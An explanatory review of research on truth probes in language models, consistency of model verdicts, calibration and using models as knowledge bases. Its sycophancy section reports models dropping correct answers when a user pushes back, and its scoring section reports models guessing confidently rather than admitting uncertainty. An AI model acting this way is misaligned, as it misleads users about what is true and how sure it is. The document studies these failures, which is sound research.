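Negation is a good test of whether a probe detects truth or something that usually accompanies it. "Paris" and "France" often appear together, so a probe may respond to that association. It would then label both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" as true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated statements, according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026).

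Marks and Tegmark designed datasets to separate truth from how probable a text is. In Llama 2 70B, true statements about cities tended to be more probable than false ones (a correlation of 0.85), but with "not" added, true statements tended to be less probable (−0.63). The model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe trained on both sets therefore can't succeed by detecting probable text or close associations.

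Probes trained this way transferred to other datasets. According to Garg, probes trained on statements about cities, with and without "not", scored 96% to 99% on negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words, while a classifier given only the text scored 50%. Even probes trained on the number comparisons, where the wording reveals the answer, scored 97% on Spanish translations, compared with 49% for the text alone. This transfer is much stronger evidence than a high score within one dataset.

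The original failure seems to depend on which layer a researcher probes. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe on city statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, their ROC-AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

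In 2024, Bürger and colleagues explained the failure by finding two directions, one that tracks truth with or without "not" and another that reverses when "not" appears. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in activations each direction accounted for. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than the reversing one. The mixture that Bürger and colleagues described therefore appears to be a stage in the model's computation.

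The general direction also has limits. One set of statements had the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had a ROC-AUC of only 0.57 on these lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations contained a usable signal, but in a different direction from the one that worked for simpler statements. Adding "Is the following correct?" to the prompt also changed the direction, and for simple facts the new one was almost unrelated to the original. A probe trained on bare statements therefore may not work when a chatbot is asked to check them.

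### True, false or neither

A model may have no information about a statement or its negation. CCS still forces their probabilities to add up to 1, and an ordinary probe can only label the statement true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds a third label, "neither". Its examples of "neither" are statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so no model can have learned whether they are true.

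Researchers tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Ordinary probes often confidently labelled invented statements true or false, even after the researchers added a step that let the probes express uncertainty. When the researchers instead asked the models directly, many favoured one answer. One version of Qwen2.5, for example, chose "false" too often.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, sAwMIL, examines every token because the most informative one may not be the last. It combines three classifiers, which separate true, false and "neither" statements, respectively, from the rest. It performed better than the other methods and transferred better to new topics. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which suggests that truth and falsehood are not two ends of one scale in the model's activations.

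Both findings depend on the invented statements. "Staakess" is an odd string of letters, so the third classifier may detect unfamiliar names instead of missing knowledge. A model that has read about Bissau but not about which country it is in might process a statement about Bissau quite differently from one about an invented place. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that more natural examples are needed. The invented statements also affect the angle between "true" and "false", because each of those classifiers had to exclude them.

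### Truth or successful recall?

A model that has learned to link Obama with Chicago may correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago" and also wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the model's internal activations are similar in both cases.

The usual steps of recall, from enriching the subject to extracting an attribute, can run normally and still produce "Chicago" in answer to the wrong question. The activations would show that the model had found a strong link between the subject and its answer, whether or not the answer was true. When a model has learned nothing about a person, it has little to retrieve, and its guess leaves different traces in the activations.

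To test this, Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual sentences. It got 3,506 right. For each error, they blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classified the error as driven by an association. This gave 1,406 such errors and 7,381 others. They trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the ROC-AUC of the probes and of the probability the model gave its answer.

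| What the method uses | Errors driven by an association | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Part of this result follows from how the researchers sorted the errors, because the first group consists of errors that depend on the subject the way correct answers do. But other measurements also support the result. Disturbing the activations at the subject's name, or at the last token, affected errors in this group and correct answers similarly.

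Association errors, the hard cases, are more common on the subjects people are likely to ask about. They made up 14% of answers about the most-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, or nearly a third of the errors, but only 1% of answers about the least-viewed. Training the model to refuse didn't solve the problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained it to decline questions that had led to the other kind of error, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of new questions that led to association errors, about the same as the 29.5% refusal rate for questions it would have answered correctly.

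These probes judged answers that the model had just produced, which is harder than judging statements written by somebody else, as most of the earlier probes did. If a model has in effect wrongly learned that Obama was born in Chicago, even a probe that reads the model perfectly will label that statement true, and only an outside source can correct it. The result is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants to catch errors, but it doesn't rule out a feature that tracks what the model treats as true.

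### Can a model hold an answer it never gives?

Sometimes the activations do favour an answer that the model doesn't give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how often by taking correct and incorrect answers to the same question and counting the pairs in which a method scores the correct one higher:

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer ranked higher}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}$$

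Under the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its activations gets a clearly higher $K$ than any method that uses only its output probabilities.

Researchers asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and the researchers added the correct answer to the set if it never came up. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. When the researchers scored each answer by the probability that the model would judge it "true", "Volvo Buses" tied with "BMW Group". A linear probe on the model's internal activations ranked "Volvo Buses" first, although the model hadn't produced that answer in any of its 1,000 attempts.

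On average, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best output-based method (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced the right answer. Using the probe to choose among each model's sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, because the right answer was often missing from the samples. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been included.

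The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from about 2,000 labelled questions on the same four relations, while the output-based methods had no such training. The comparison also included only three output-based methods, none of which let the model think before answering. When Vazhentsev and colleagues let small models explain briefly before answering, asking the models worked about as well as using a probe.

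Comparing a probe with a weak output-based method can make the probe look better than it is. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a difference-of-means direction beat five small models' own scores by up to 32 percentage points on multiple-choice questions about science and other subjects. Those scores came from the probability of each answer's text, which depends on wording as well as truth, so part of the direction's lead may come from the choice of comparison. The paper has also appeared as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, a title that suggests a much more cautious conclusion.

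Calderon and colleagues suggest that much apparently hidden knowledge is just hard to recall, and the right prompt would bring it out. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) supports this with an experiment on words that models had failed to produce in 21 attempts. Giving the model one piece of the word's form raised its success rate by 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese, compared with trying again without the clue. Clues to made-up words yielded almost nothing, so the clue wasn't just making the model produce any word that began that way.

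The two views are compatible, because a probe may still detect a fact in a model's activations when the model has difficulty recalling it. But they differ on whether a researcher needs the activations to find that fact.

### When would a truth direction count as a belief?

A probe may find a pattern that the model never uses, so the probe's accuracy alone doesn't make the pattern a belief. Philosophers, including Herrmann and Levinstein, have proposed further conditions that a belief must meet. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad apply several of them. The table also includes logical consistency, which CCS was designed around.

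| Condition | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|
| It distinguishes true from false on new statements of the same kind | Yes for simple facts, but poorly for errors driven by an association |
| It respects logic | Yes for "not" and "and" in simple statements about cities, from the middle layers on |
| It works across subjects and tasks | Partly: it transfers between simple facts, but often fails on counting and longer sums |
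| Its strength reflects how confident the model is | Not for ordinary probes, whose scores may reflect the probe's own uncertainty |
| The model uses it | Some evidence in open models |

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information about truth in its activations by changing them. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then replaced some of its activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto. This pushed the model's answer towards "true" when they replaced activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement or just before the answer. The effect at the end of the statement suggests that the model had gathered information about the whole statement there. They also report that changing activations directly, rather than copying them from another prompt, made models treat false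 statements as true and true statements as false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether such changes affect truth in particular. They shifted the model's activations along a truth direction after an unfinished statement such as "The city of Riga is in", then compared the effect on the correct ending, "Latvia", with the effect on a random ending of the same length. The two effects differed by 0.44 standard deviations with sAwMIL's direction and 0.16 with the difference-of-means direction. Marks and Tegmark had found the difference of means most effective among the methods they compared, but they were changing how a model judged statements, not how it finished them.

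Most of these experiments used open models with no more than 14 billion parameters, and the largest model had 70 billion. Poulis and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings hold for larger models or for models that reason before answering. With a reasoning model, a researcher has to decide when to read the activations, since the model may treat a statement as true at the start of its thinking and reject it halfway through.

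## Are a model's verdicts consistent, and does its confidence mean anything?

A user can check a model's verdicts against each other without reading its activations or knowing the right answers. If a model calls both a statement and its negation true, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. Recent models are mostly consistent when a statement is reworded in simple ways, but they still change many verdicts when it contains stacked negations or the words "I believe that", or when the user disagrees. Their confidence can help a user identify doubtful verdicts, but not errors that a model has learned as facts.

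### What consistency requires

Consistent verdicts follow four rules.

- **Paraphrase:** two statements with the same meaning get the same verdict.
- **Negation:** a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts, or "I don't know" for both.
- **Implication:** a model that accepts some statements also accepts whatever follows from them. If an albatross is a bird and all birds are animals, an albatross is an animal.
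- **Probability:** the probabilities of a statement $s$ and its negation add up to one, so $P(s)+P(\text{not } s)=1$.

Suppose a model gives "Perth is west of Adelaide" a probability of 80% and, in a separate conversation, gives "Perth is not west of Adelaide" 40%. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, so the second answer implies 60% for the first statement, and the model has in effect given two different estimates. Anyone who treated its figures as fair prices for bets would pay 80p for a ticket worth £1 if Perth is west of Adelaide and 40p for a ticket worth £1 if it isn't. They would spend £1.20 and get back £1, a certain loss of 20p.

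Averaging the two estimates gives 70% for the statement and 30% for its negation. These add up to 100%, as they should, but that doesn't show that 70% is a good estimate. Burns and colleagues trained a probe without labels, using a method that penalised it when its probabilities for a statement and its negation didn't add up to 100%. Meeting that condition didn't show that the probe's estimates were good either.

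A contradiction therefore proves that the model has made a mistake, but consistency doesn't prove that its verdicts are correct. A model that got every statement backwards would still satisfy the paraphrase and negation rules perfectly.

### Rewording and negation

Early models were inconsistent when statements were negated or reworded. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2020) found that BERT filled the gaps in "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with the same word, "fly". *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested models of the time on 328 wordings of 38 relations, such as where a person was born, and found that their answers often changed with the wording.

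Making a model larger doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts. The 2025 survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* describes an experiment in which Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 350 yes-or-no questions, mostly short logic puzzles. They wrote four more versions of each question. One version might put a sentence into the passive voice, which doesn't change the logic. Another might use the contrapositive, which turns "If it is raining, the ground is wet" into "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right.

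| Model | Original question | All five versions | Original and contrapositive | Original and double negation | Original and passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, more thinking | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, more thinking | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

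GPT-5.4-mini got nearly every original question right but made at least one mistake in two-fifths of the sets. The "all five" column is a harsh measure, since a model that was right 95% of the time on each version, with independent mistakes, would get all five right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The other columns are more informative, and show that the passive voice caused almost no trouble and that the errors came from rearranged logic. Calderon and colleagues similarly found that rewording a factual question made no detectable difference to large models.

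Thinking raised the share of sets that GPT-5.4 got entirely right from 50% to 94% on stacked negations, but lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". The drop occurred because the model answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions, and the answer key counted all 119 answers as wrong. Gu and Chen attribute this to excessive caution. Another possible explanation is that some of the questions are ambiguous. In modern logic, "all unicorns are white" doesn't imply that any unicorns exist, so a careful reasoner may decline to conclude that some unicorns are white. Gu and Chen checked the answer key by hand but did not measure agreement between independent annotators.

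Negation causes more trouble when a model has to supply the answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, prompts in an ordinary form and in a negated form that ruled out the answer to the ordinary one. Depending on the model, the answer changed only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time. Otherwise the model repeated the answer that the negation had excluded, much as BERT did with birds. Judging a finished statement may be easier, because the model doesn't have to avoid the most familiar word.

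### Does a statement entail itself?

*Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models from around 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on the simplest possible inference, from a sentence to itself. The test used 180 sentences from mathematics research papers on category theory. For one of them, "We do not include any guiding examples," a model answered that the sentence did not entail itself. Its explanation correctly stated that the premise and hypothesis were identical, then concluded that neither entailed the other because they conveyed the same information.

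Such failures are very rare. When the researchers repeated the test with more sentences, they found three in 2,312 pairs, or about 0.13%.

A different rule, that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, failed far more often. When de Paiva and colleagues swapped the premise and hypothesis in 495 cases, the verdict of contradiction did not hold in both directions in 49 (about 10%). In a sample of pairs that GPT-4 had written to be neutral, it later judged 41% to be entailments. Some of those later verdicts may have been right, since the mathematicians who reviewed the sample also rejected some of GPT-4's labels.

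A separate program can make a model's answers follow logical rules. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* describes a 2021 system called BeliefBank, which stored a model's answers and searched for changes that would remove the contradictions while overriding as little of the model's confidence as possible. Suppose a model is 95% confident that an albatross is a bird but only 60% confident that an albatross is not an animal. Given the rule that all birds are animals, the program would reverse the second verdict, which is wrong, because the model is less confident in it. If the model had been very confident in a false statement, the program would have changed correct verdicts to fit it.

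### "I believe that"

A statement about what somebody believes can be true even when the belief is false. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested 24 models on this distinction. In one task, the user says, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.2% when X was true and 64.4% when it was false. For DeepSeek R1, the figures were over 90% and 14.4%.

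According to Nature Asia's press release on the paper (2025), models from GPT-4o onwards averaged about 91% accuracy when asked directly whether a claim was true. They were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, because they corrected the user instead. But when the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that X", their accuracy fell by only 1.6% if the belief was false.

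In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) traced the problem to models confusing one task with another. They gave ten open models the same kind of question with 18 different expressions of belief. On average, the models were 28 percentage points less accurate on false claims than on true ones after "I believe", and 50 points less accurate after "I vaguely remember". After "I seriously doubt", the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

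An automatic judge then found that in about 43% of a sample of their reasoning, the models checked whether the claim was true without being asked. When the claim was false, they answered correctly only 25% of the time after such a check, compared with 76% without one. The models could often do the task, and the checking was at least partly to blame for their errors. For "believe" and three similar expressions, telling the models not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, while telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%.

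Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models. The closest evidence on those models comes from a different test, of whether models can keep track of what each person in a conversation knows. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 when credit required answering every version of a question correctly, compared with 87.5 for people and 12.3 for the best model of 2023.

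This matters for checking summaries. If an article reports that a minister believes a tax cut will pay for itself, it supports the sentence "The minister believes that the tax cut will pay for itself", even if economists disagree with the minister. A checker that judges the minister's claim about the tax cut will wrongly reject the sentence. The small drop for third-person beliefs suggests that newer models rarely make this mistake, at least in short, explicit cases.

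### When the user disagrees

Models also change their verdicts under social pressure. Researchers call this "sycophancy", a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises an early study by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by an average of 17%.

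A test of how models respond to pushback should count both the mistakes they correct and the right answers they abandon. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports both for a Qwen and a Llama model. When their first answer was right, pushback made them switch to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, respectively. When their first answer was wrong, they switched to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. At the Qwen model's rates, if 80 of its 100 answers were right, challenging all of them would leave about 49 right. Challenging every answer would help overall only if fewer than about 23 were right at first. The odds of correcting a mistake are more favorable with true-or-false verdicts, because a model that switches from a wrong verdict always switches to the right one.

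*Not One Belief* (2026) found the same imbalance with short factual questions. Models abandoned correct answers when challenged without new information, but neither challenging them nor asking again corrected their wrong answers.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 commercial models, including several of the newest. They replayed a conversation in which a model had already answered, added one line from the user and asked for the verdict again. They then replayed the same conversation without that line. The effect of the pressure is the difference between the two:

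$$\Delta = P(\text{verdict changes}\mid\text{user's line}) - P(\text{verdict changes}\mid\text{no line})$$

The subtraction matters because models sometimes change their verdict when simply asked again. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of two kinds of line from the user on verdicts about 240 short moral stories. One states the opposite opinion fairly confidently, and the other mildly questions the answer without offering an alternative.

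| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure are almost unrelated, so a single sycophancy score would be misleading. Claude Opus 5 did not yield to either kind, even on stories it was nearly undecided about.

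The stories have no agreed right answers, so these changes aren't necessarily errors. For the other models, the effects were much larger on stories where a model's answers had varied from one attempt to the next. But even on stories where Claude Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict in all 21 attempts, its verdict changed 17.5 percentage points more often when the prompt included a line with the user's opinion than when no line was added.

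Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic questions, which do have right answers. Under pressure, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new working. A derivation that the researchers inserted into the conversation could make a model keep a wrong answer as well as a right one.

Someone who doubts a verdict is safest starting a new conversation and asking about the statement neutrally, because either kind of objection can change the verdict without giving the model new evidence.

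### Asking for a probability

Since a model's verdict can change so easily, a measure of the model's confidence would help. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes one called P(True). Kadavath and colleagues showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false, and used the probability of "A" as the next token as the measure of confidence. A user can replace the model's answer with someone else's statement.

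Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The models' estimates also improved when the prompt included several of their own answers before the question about one of them.

Later training can undo good calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) on a set of multiple-choice questions. The error was 0.7 percentage points after the first stage of training and 7.4 points after further training on human feedback. Predicting text encourages calibration, but training on human feedback rewards a model for answers people prefer, which can push nearly all the probability onto one option.

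Some of the damage is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that their further-trained models were overconfident, but that one correction, called temperature scaling, mostly fixed it. For a true-or-false question, it divides the log-odds by a constant $T$:

$$p_{\text{new}}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

With $T=2.5$, the value they used, a confidence of 98% becomes about 83%, while 50% stays at 50%. The correction brings the model's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy. It never changes which verdict the model rates more likely or how its verdicts rank by confidence, so it doesn't help separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

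Outsiders can't easily apply this to the leading commercial models, whose interfaces don't return token probabilities. They have to rely on stated confidence, which is coarser but can still help them pick out doubtful verdicts.

### Why tests reward guessing

A model that can detect its own uncertainty could report it, but most tests don't reward it for doing so. Suppose a test of 100 questions gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model can reliably answer 60 of the questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it declines to answer those 40, but if it guesses, it averages 64 points and 36 wrong answers. Developers who choose models by score will therefore favor models that guess.

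Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, answering with a probability $p$ of being right earns an average of

$$p-\lambda(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when $p>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of three, it should be more than 75% sure. In the example, a one-point penalty would cut the guesser's score to 64 − 36 = 28 and leave the cautious model on 60.

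True-or-false tests need a higher penalty for wrong answers than tests with open questions. A blind guess has a 50% chance of being right, so if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, guessing scores zero on average, the same as "I don't know". The penalty has to be more than one point before "I don't know" becomes a better choice than guessing blindly.

The SimpleQA results published in February 2026 show how much the scoring matters. The table adds two penalties to the four models' figures.

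| Model | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | One-point penalty | Three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 1% | 71 | 43 | −13 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 7% | 49 | 5 | −83 |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 4% | 49 | 2 | −92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 33% | 37 | 7 | −53 |

Claude comes last by 12 points with no penalty, but moves ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4 with a one-point penalty. With a three-point penalty, all four models score below zero, which is what a program that declines every question would score. The penalties were added after the models had answered, and a model that knew about them in advance might decline more often.

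Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, Gemini gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 97%, Grok on 92%, GPT-5 on 86% and Claude on 48%. Gemini answered the most questions correctly, so its users would see fewer wrong answers overall, but they would get almost no warning about the ones that remained.

### Asking again

A user can also estimate confidence by asking the same question several times and counting the verdicts. This works well against random error, but it makes a consistent error look more certain. If a model gives the right verdict 60% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts will be right 68% of the time. But if it has learned something false and gives the wrong verdict 90% of the time, the majority of five will be wrong 99% of the time.

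*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a more demanding consistency check. The model writes several explanations assuming a claim is true and several assuming it is false, and an NLI model measures how much the two sets contradict each other. Given the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, a model that has learned the right answer should mention Canberra under both assumptions, but one that has firmly learned the wrong answer would presumably name Sydney just as consistently.

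### Cross-examination

Lawyers test a witness's honesty by asking about related matters and looking for contradictions. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to language models. One model, the examinee, makes a claim. A second, the examiner, asks it questions and follow-up questions, usually six or seven in all, then decides whether the claim is correct. Both can be copies of the same model with different instructions.

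In one example, the examinee claims that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to have a beard. When questioned, it answers that Roman emperors did not commonly wear beards and that no known record or painting shows Augustus with one. The examiner rejects the claim.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. The following counts are calculated from their percentages for one dataset, LAMA. In that test, ChatGPT played both roles and had made about 191 false claims.

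| Method | False claims rejected (of about 191) | True claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Asking "Are you sure?" | 48 | 10 |
| Majority of three cross-examinations | 145 | 22 |

Cross-examination caught three times as many errors and wrongly rejected about twelve more true claims. It also took many more calls to the model. The models tested were from 2023 and did not think before answering. A model that checks related facts in its own thinking may already get part of the benefit.

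### Why agreement doesn't expose a shared error

Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the cross-examinations to see why some failed. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also given false answers to its questions. One such claim was that an octahedron has eight vertices. When questioned, the examinee repeated this and said that three edges meet at each vertex. Its answers were consistent with each other because they describe a cube. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each.

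The researchers also had ChatGPT invent false claims on request, such as one that placed the French town of Fontenay in Antarctica. Going by the majority verdict of three cross-examinations, the examiner rejected 87% to 99% of these claims, depending on the dataset, but only 76% to 84% of the false claims that ChatGPT had made by mistake. This suggests that mistakes are harder to catch because they may fit the model's other answers, which an invented claim contradicts.

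Using several different models helps only as far as they make different mistakes. In the mathematical study, five models all gave the same verdict on 163 of 279 pairs, but the human label differed on eight of those. In one of these, the models judged that a conclusion about monopoles in general followed from a premise about "magnetic monopoles", and the mathematicians disagreed. Some of the eight were debatable, so the human labels may be wrong in a few cases.

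Even models from different companies make some of the same errors. In Do Rosario and Atef's comparison, Jev and GPT-6 Astra each disagreed with the human labels about 21% of the time. When the two models agreed with each other, they were wrong by those labels 15.7% of the time, whereas independent errors would have made this 6.5%. Agreement reduced the risk of error by only about a quarter, though some of the shared errors come from mislabelled claims.

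## Can a language model serve as a knowledge base?

A language model holds many facts that no database contains, but it doesn't offer the guarantees people expect from a knowledge base. It has no separate record for each person or place, it can't reliably list everything that matches a query, and it doesn't record where a fact came from. Correcting one fact can also leave related answers wrong. Copying a model's facts into a real database fixes some of these problems, but doesn't supply the missing sources.

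### What a knowledge base guarantees

Wikidata and similar knowledge bases store facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Alan Turing, place of death, Wilmslow). In 2021 Razniewski and colleagues compared these knowledge bases with GPT-3, mostly using questions about Turing.

| Guarantee | In a knowledge base | In GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified things | Each person or place has its own code, even when names coincide | It continued "Turing was a famous" with "mathematician" but also "computer", mixing up the man and the Turing machine |
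| Explicit facts | Anyone can look up whether a fact is there, and Wikidata can record that no answer exists | It named several astronauts as the first woman on the moon, where no woman had landed |
| Complete lists | A query returns every matching entry, such as all 73 winners of the Turing Award at the time | It gave right and wrong names together, with no sign of where to stop |
| Sources | An entry can cite a document | It said that Turing died in Warrington and gave no source |
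| Separate corrections | An editor can change one entry and leave the rest alone | It offered no way to replace "Warrington" |

Razniewski and colleagues guessed that "Warrington" came from reports of a memorial plaque on Warrington Crescent in London, near Turing's birthplace, but they had no way to confirm this.

A knowledge base guarantees access to everything it stores, but it may not store every true fact. Wikidata listed the computer scientist Yann LeCun as a French citizen and omitted his American citizenship. GPT-3 did no better. It assigned a probability of 67% to France, 26% to Canada, where he is not a citizen, and very little to the United States.

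### Training a model on a database

GPT-3 learned from ordinary text, which mentions some facts thousands of times and others once. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) largely avoided this uneven coverage by training models directly on 46 million Wikidata triples. They trained two versions of T5 and two of Llama 2 to produce a triple's object from its subject and relation, such as "Leonhard Romeis" from "Palaeontological Museum, Munich" and "architect". To speed up learning, they trained more often on the triples that the models were getting wrong.

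The researchers then tested the models on 10,000 of these same triples. The best, Llama 2 13B, scored 81.6 out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit for answers sharing some words with the right one. T5-large scored 63.1. All four models did worse on rare subjects and relations, while a database would have returned every triple exactly.

The models could use the Wikidata triples they had memorised to answer questions in ordinary language. After further training on questions such as "Who is the author of Binary?", they answered better than versions that had never seen the triples.

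Inference was harder for the models. He et al. tested 1,050 facts whose reverse was missing from the training triples. As training went on, the models got better at the original facts but hardly improved on the reverse ones, which is another case of the reversal curse. A database doesn't have this problem, because a query can search for every building whose architect is Leonhard Romeis.

The models did better at combining two facts, such as working out a person's country of birth from the town where they were born and the country that town is in. Training on Wikidata improved their scores on 1,200 such cases, but memorising more facts stopped helping after a certain point.

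The experiment can't show whether a model could learn complete lists. When a subject had several correct answers for one relation, He and colleagues kept one at random to avoid ambiguity, so the models never saw the full set. These were also older models that answered without thinking, and Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps most with reverse questions.

### Writing out what a model knows

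Another approach is to ask an existing model for its facts and store the answers in a database. Razniewski's group has done this three times under the name GPTKB. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes the procedure for the latest version, GPTKB 2.0.

1. **Ask about one subject.** The process starts with Vannevar Bush, an American engineer. GPT-5.1 lists facts about Bush as triples.
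2. **Find new subjects.** A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, decides whether each object is a named thing, such as a university, or only a value, such as a date.
3. **Check whether the thing already has an entry.** The system finds the five existing entries with the most similar names, and GPT-5-mini either picks a match or marks the thing as new. The triple supplies the context. In (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich), "Munich" is a 2005 film and not the city.
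4. **Describe each new thing.** GPT-5.1 writes a short description, which helps later steps distinguish things that share a name. A second check then compares the new thing with existing entries of exactly that name.
5. **Repeat.** Each new thing becomes a subject to ask about.

The starting point matters little, because almost any subject soon leads to well-known places and events. The table compares the three versions. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built the first in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) analysed the second in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*.

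| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that supplied the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Subjects | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Share of sampled triples judged true | 31% | 75% | 93–95% |
| Cost | $3,500 | over $14,000 | about $7,000 |

The rise from 31% to more than 90% overstates how much the models improved. For the first version, an automatic judge compared each triple with five search results and rated 31% true, 61% "plausible" (consistent with the results but not stated in them), and only 8% implausible or false. For GPTKB 2.0, the judge also saw a description of the triple's subject. When the researchers removed the description, the share judged true fell from 92.8% to 80%, according to a companion paper, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026).

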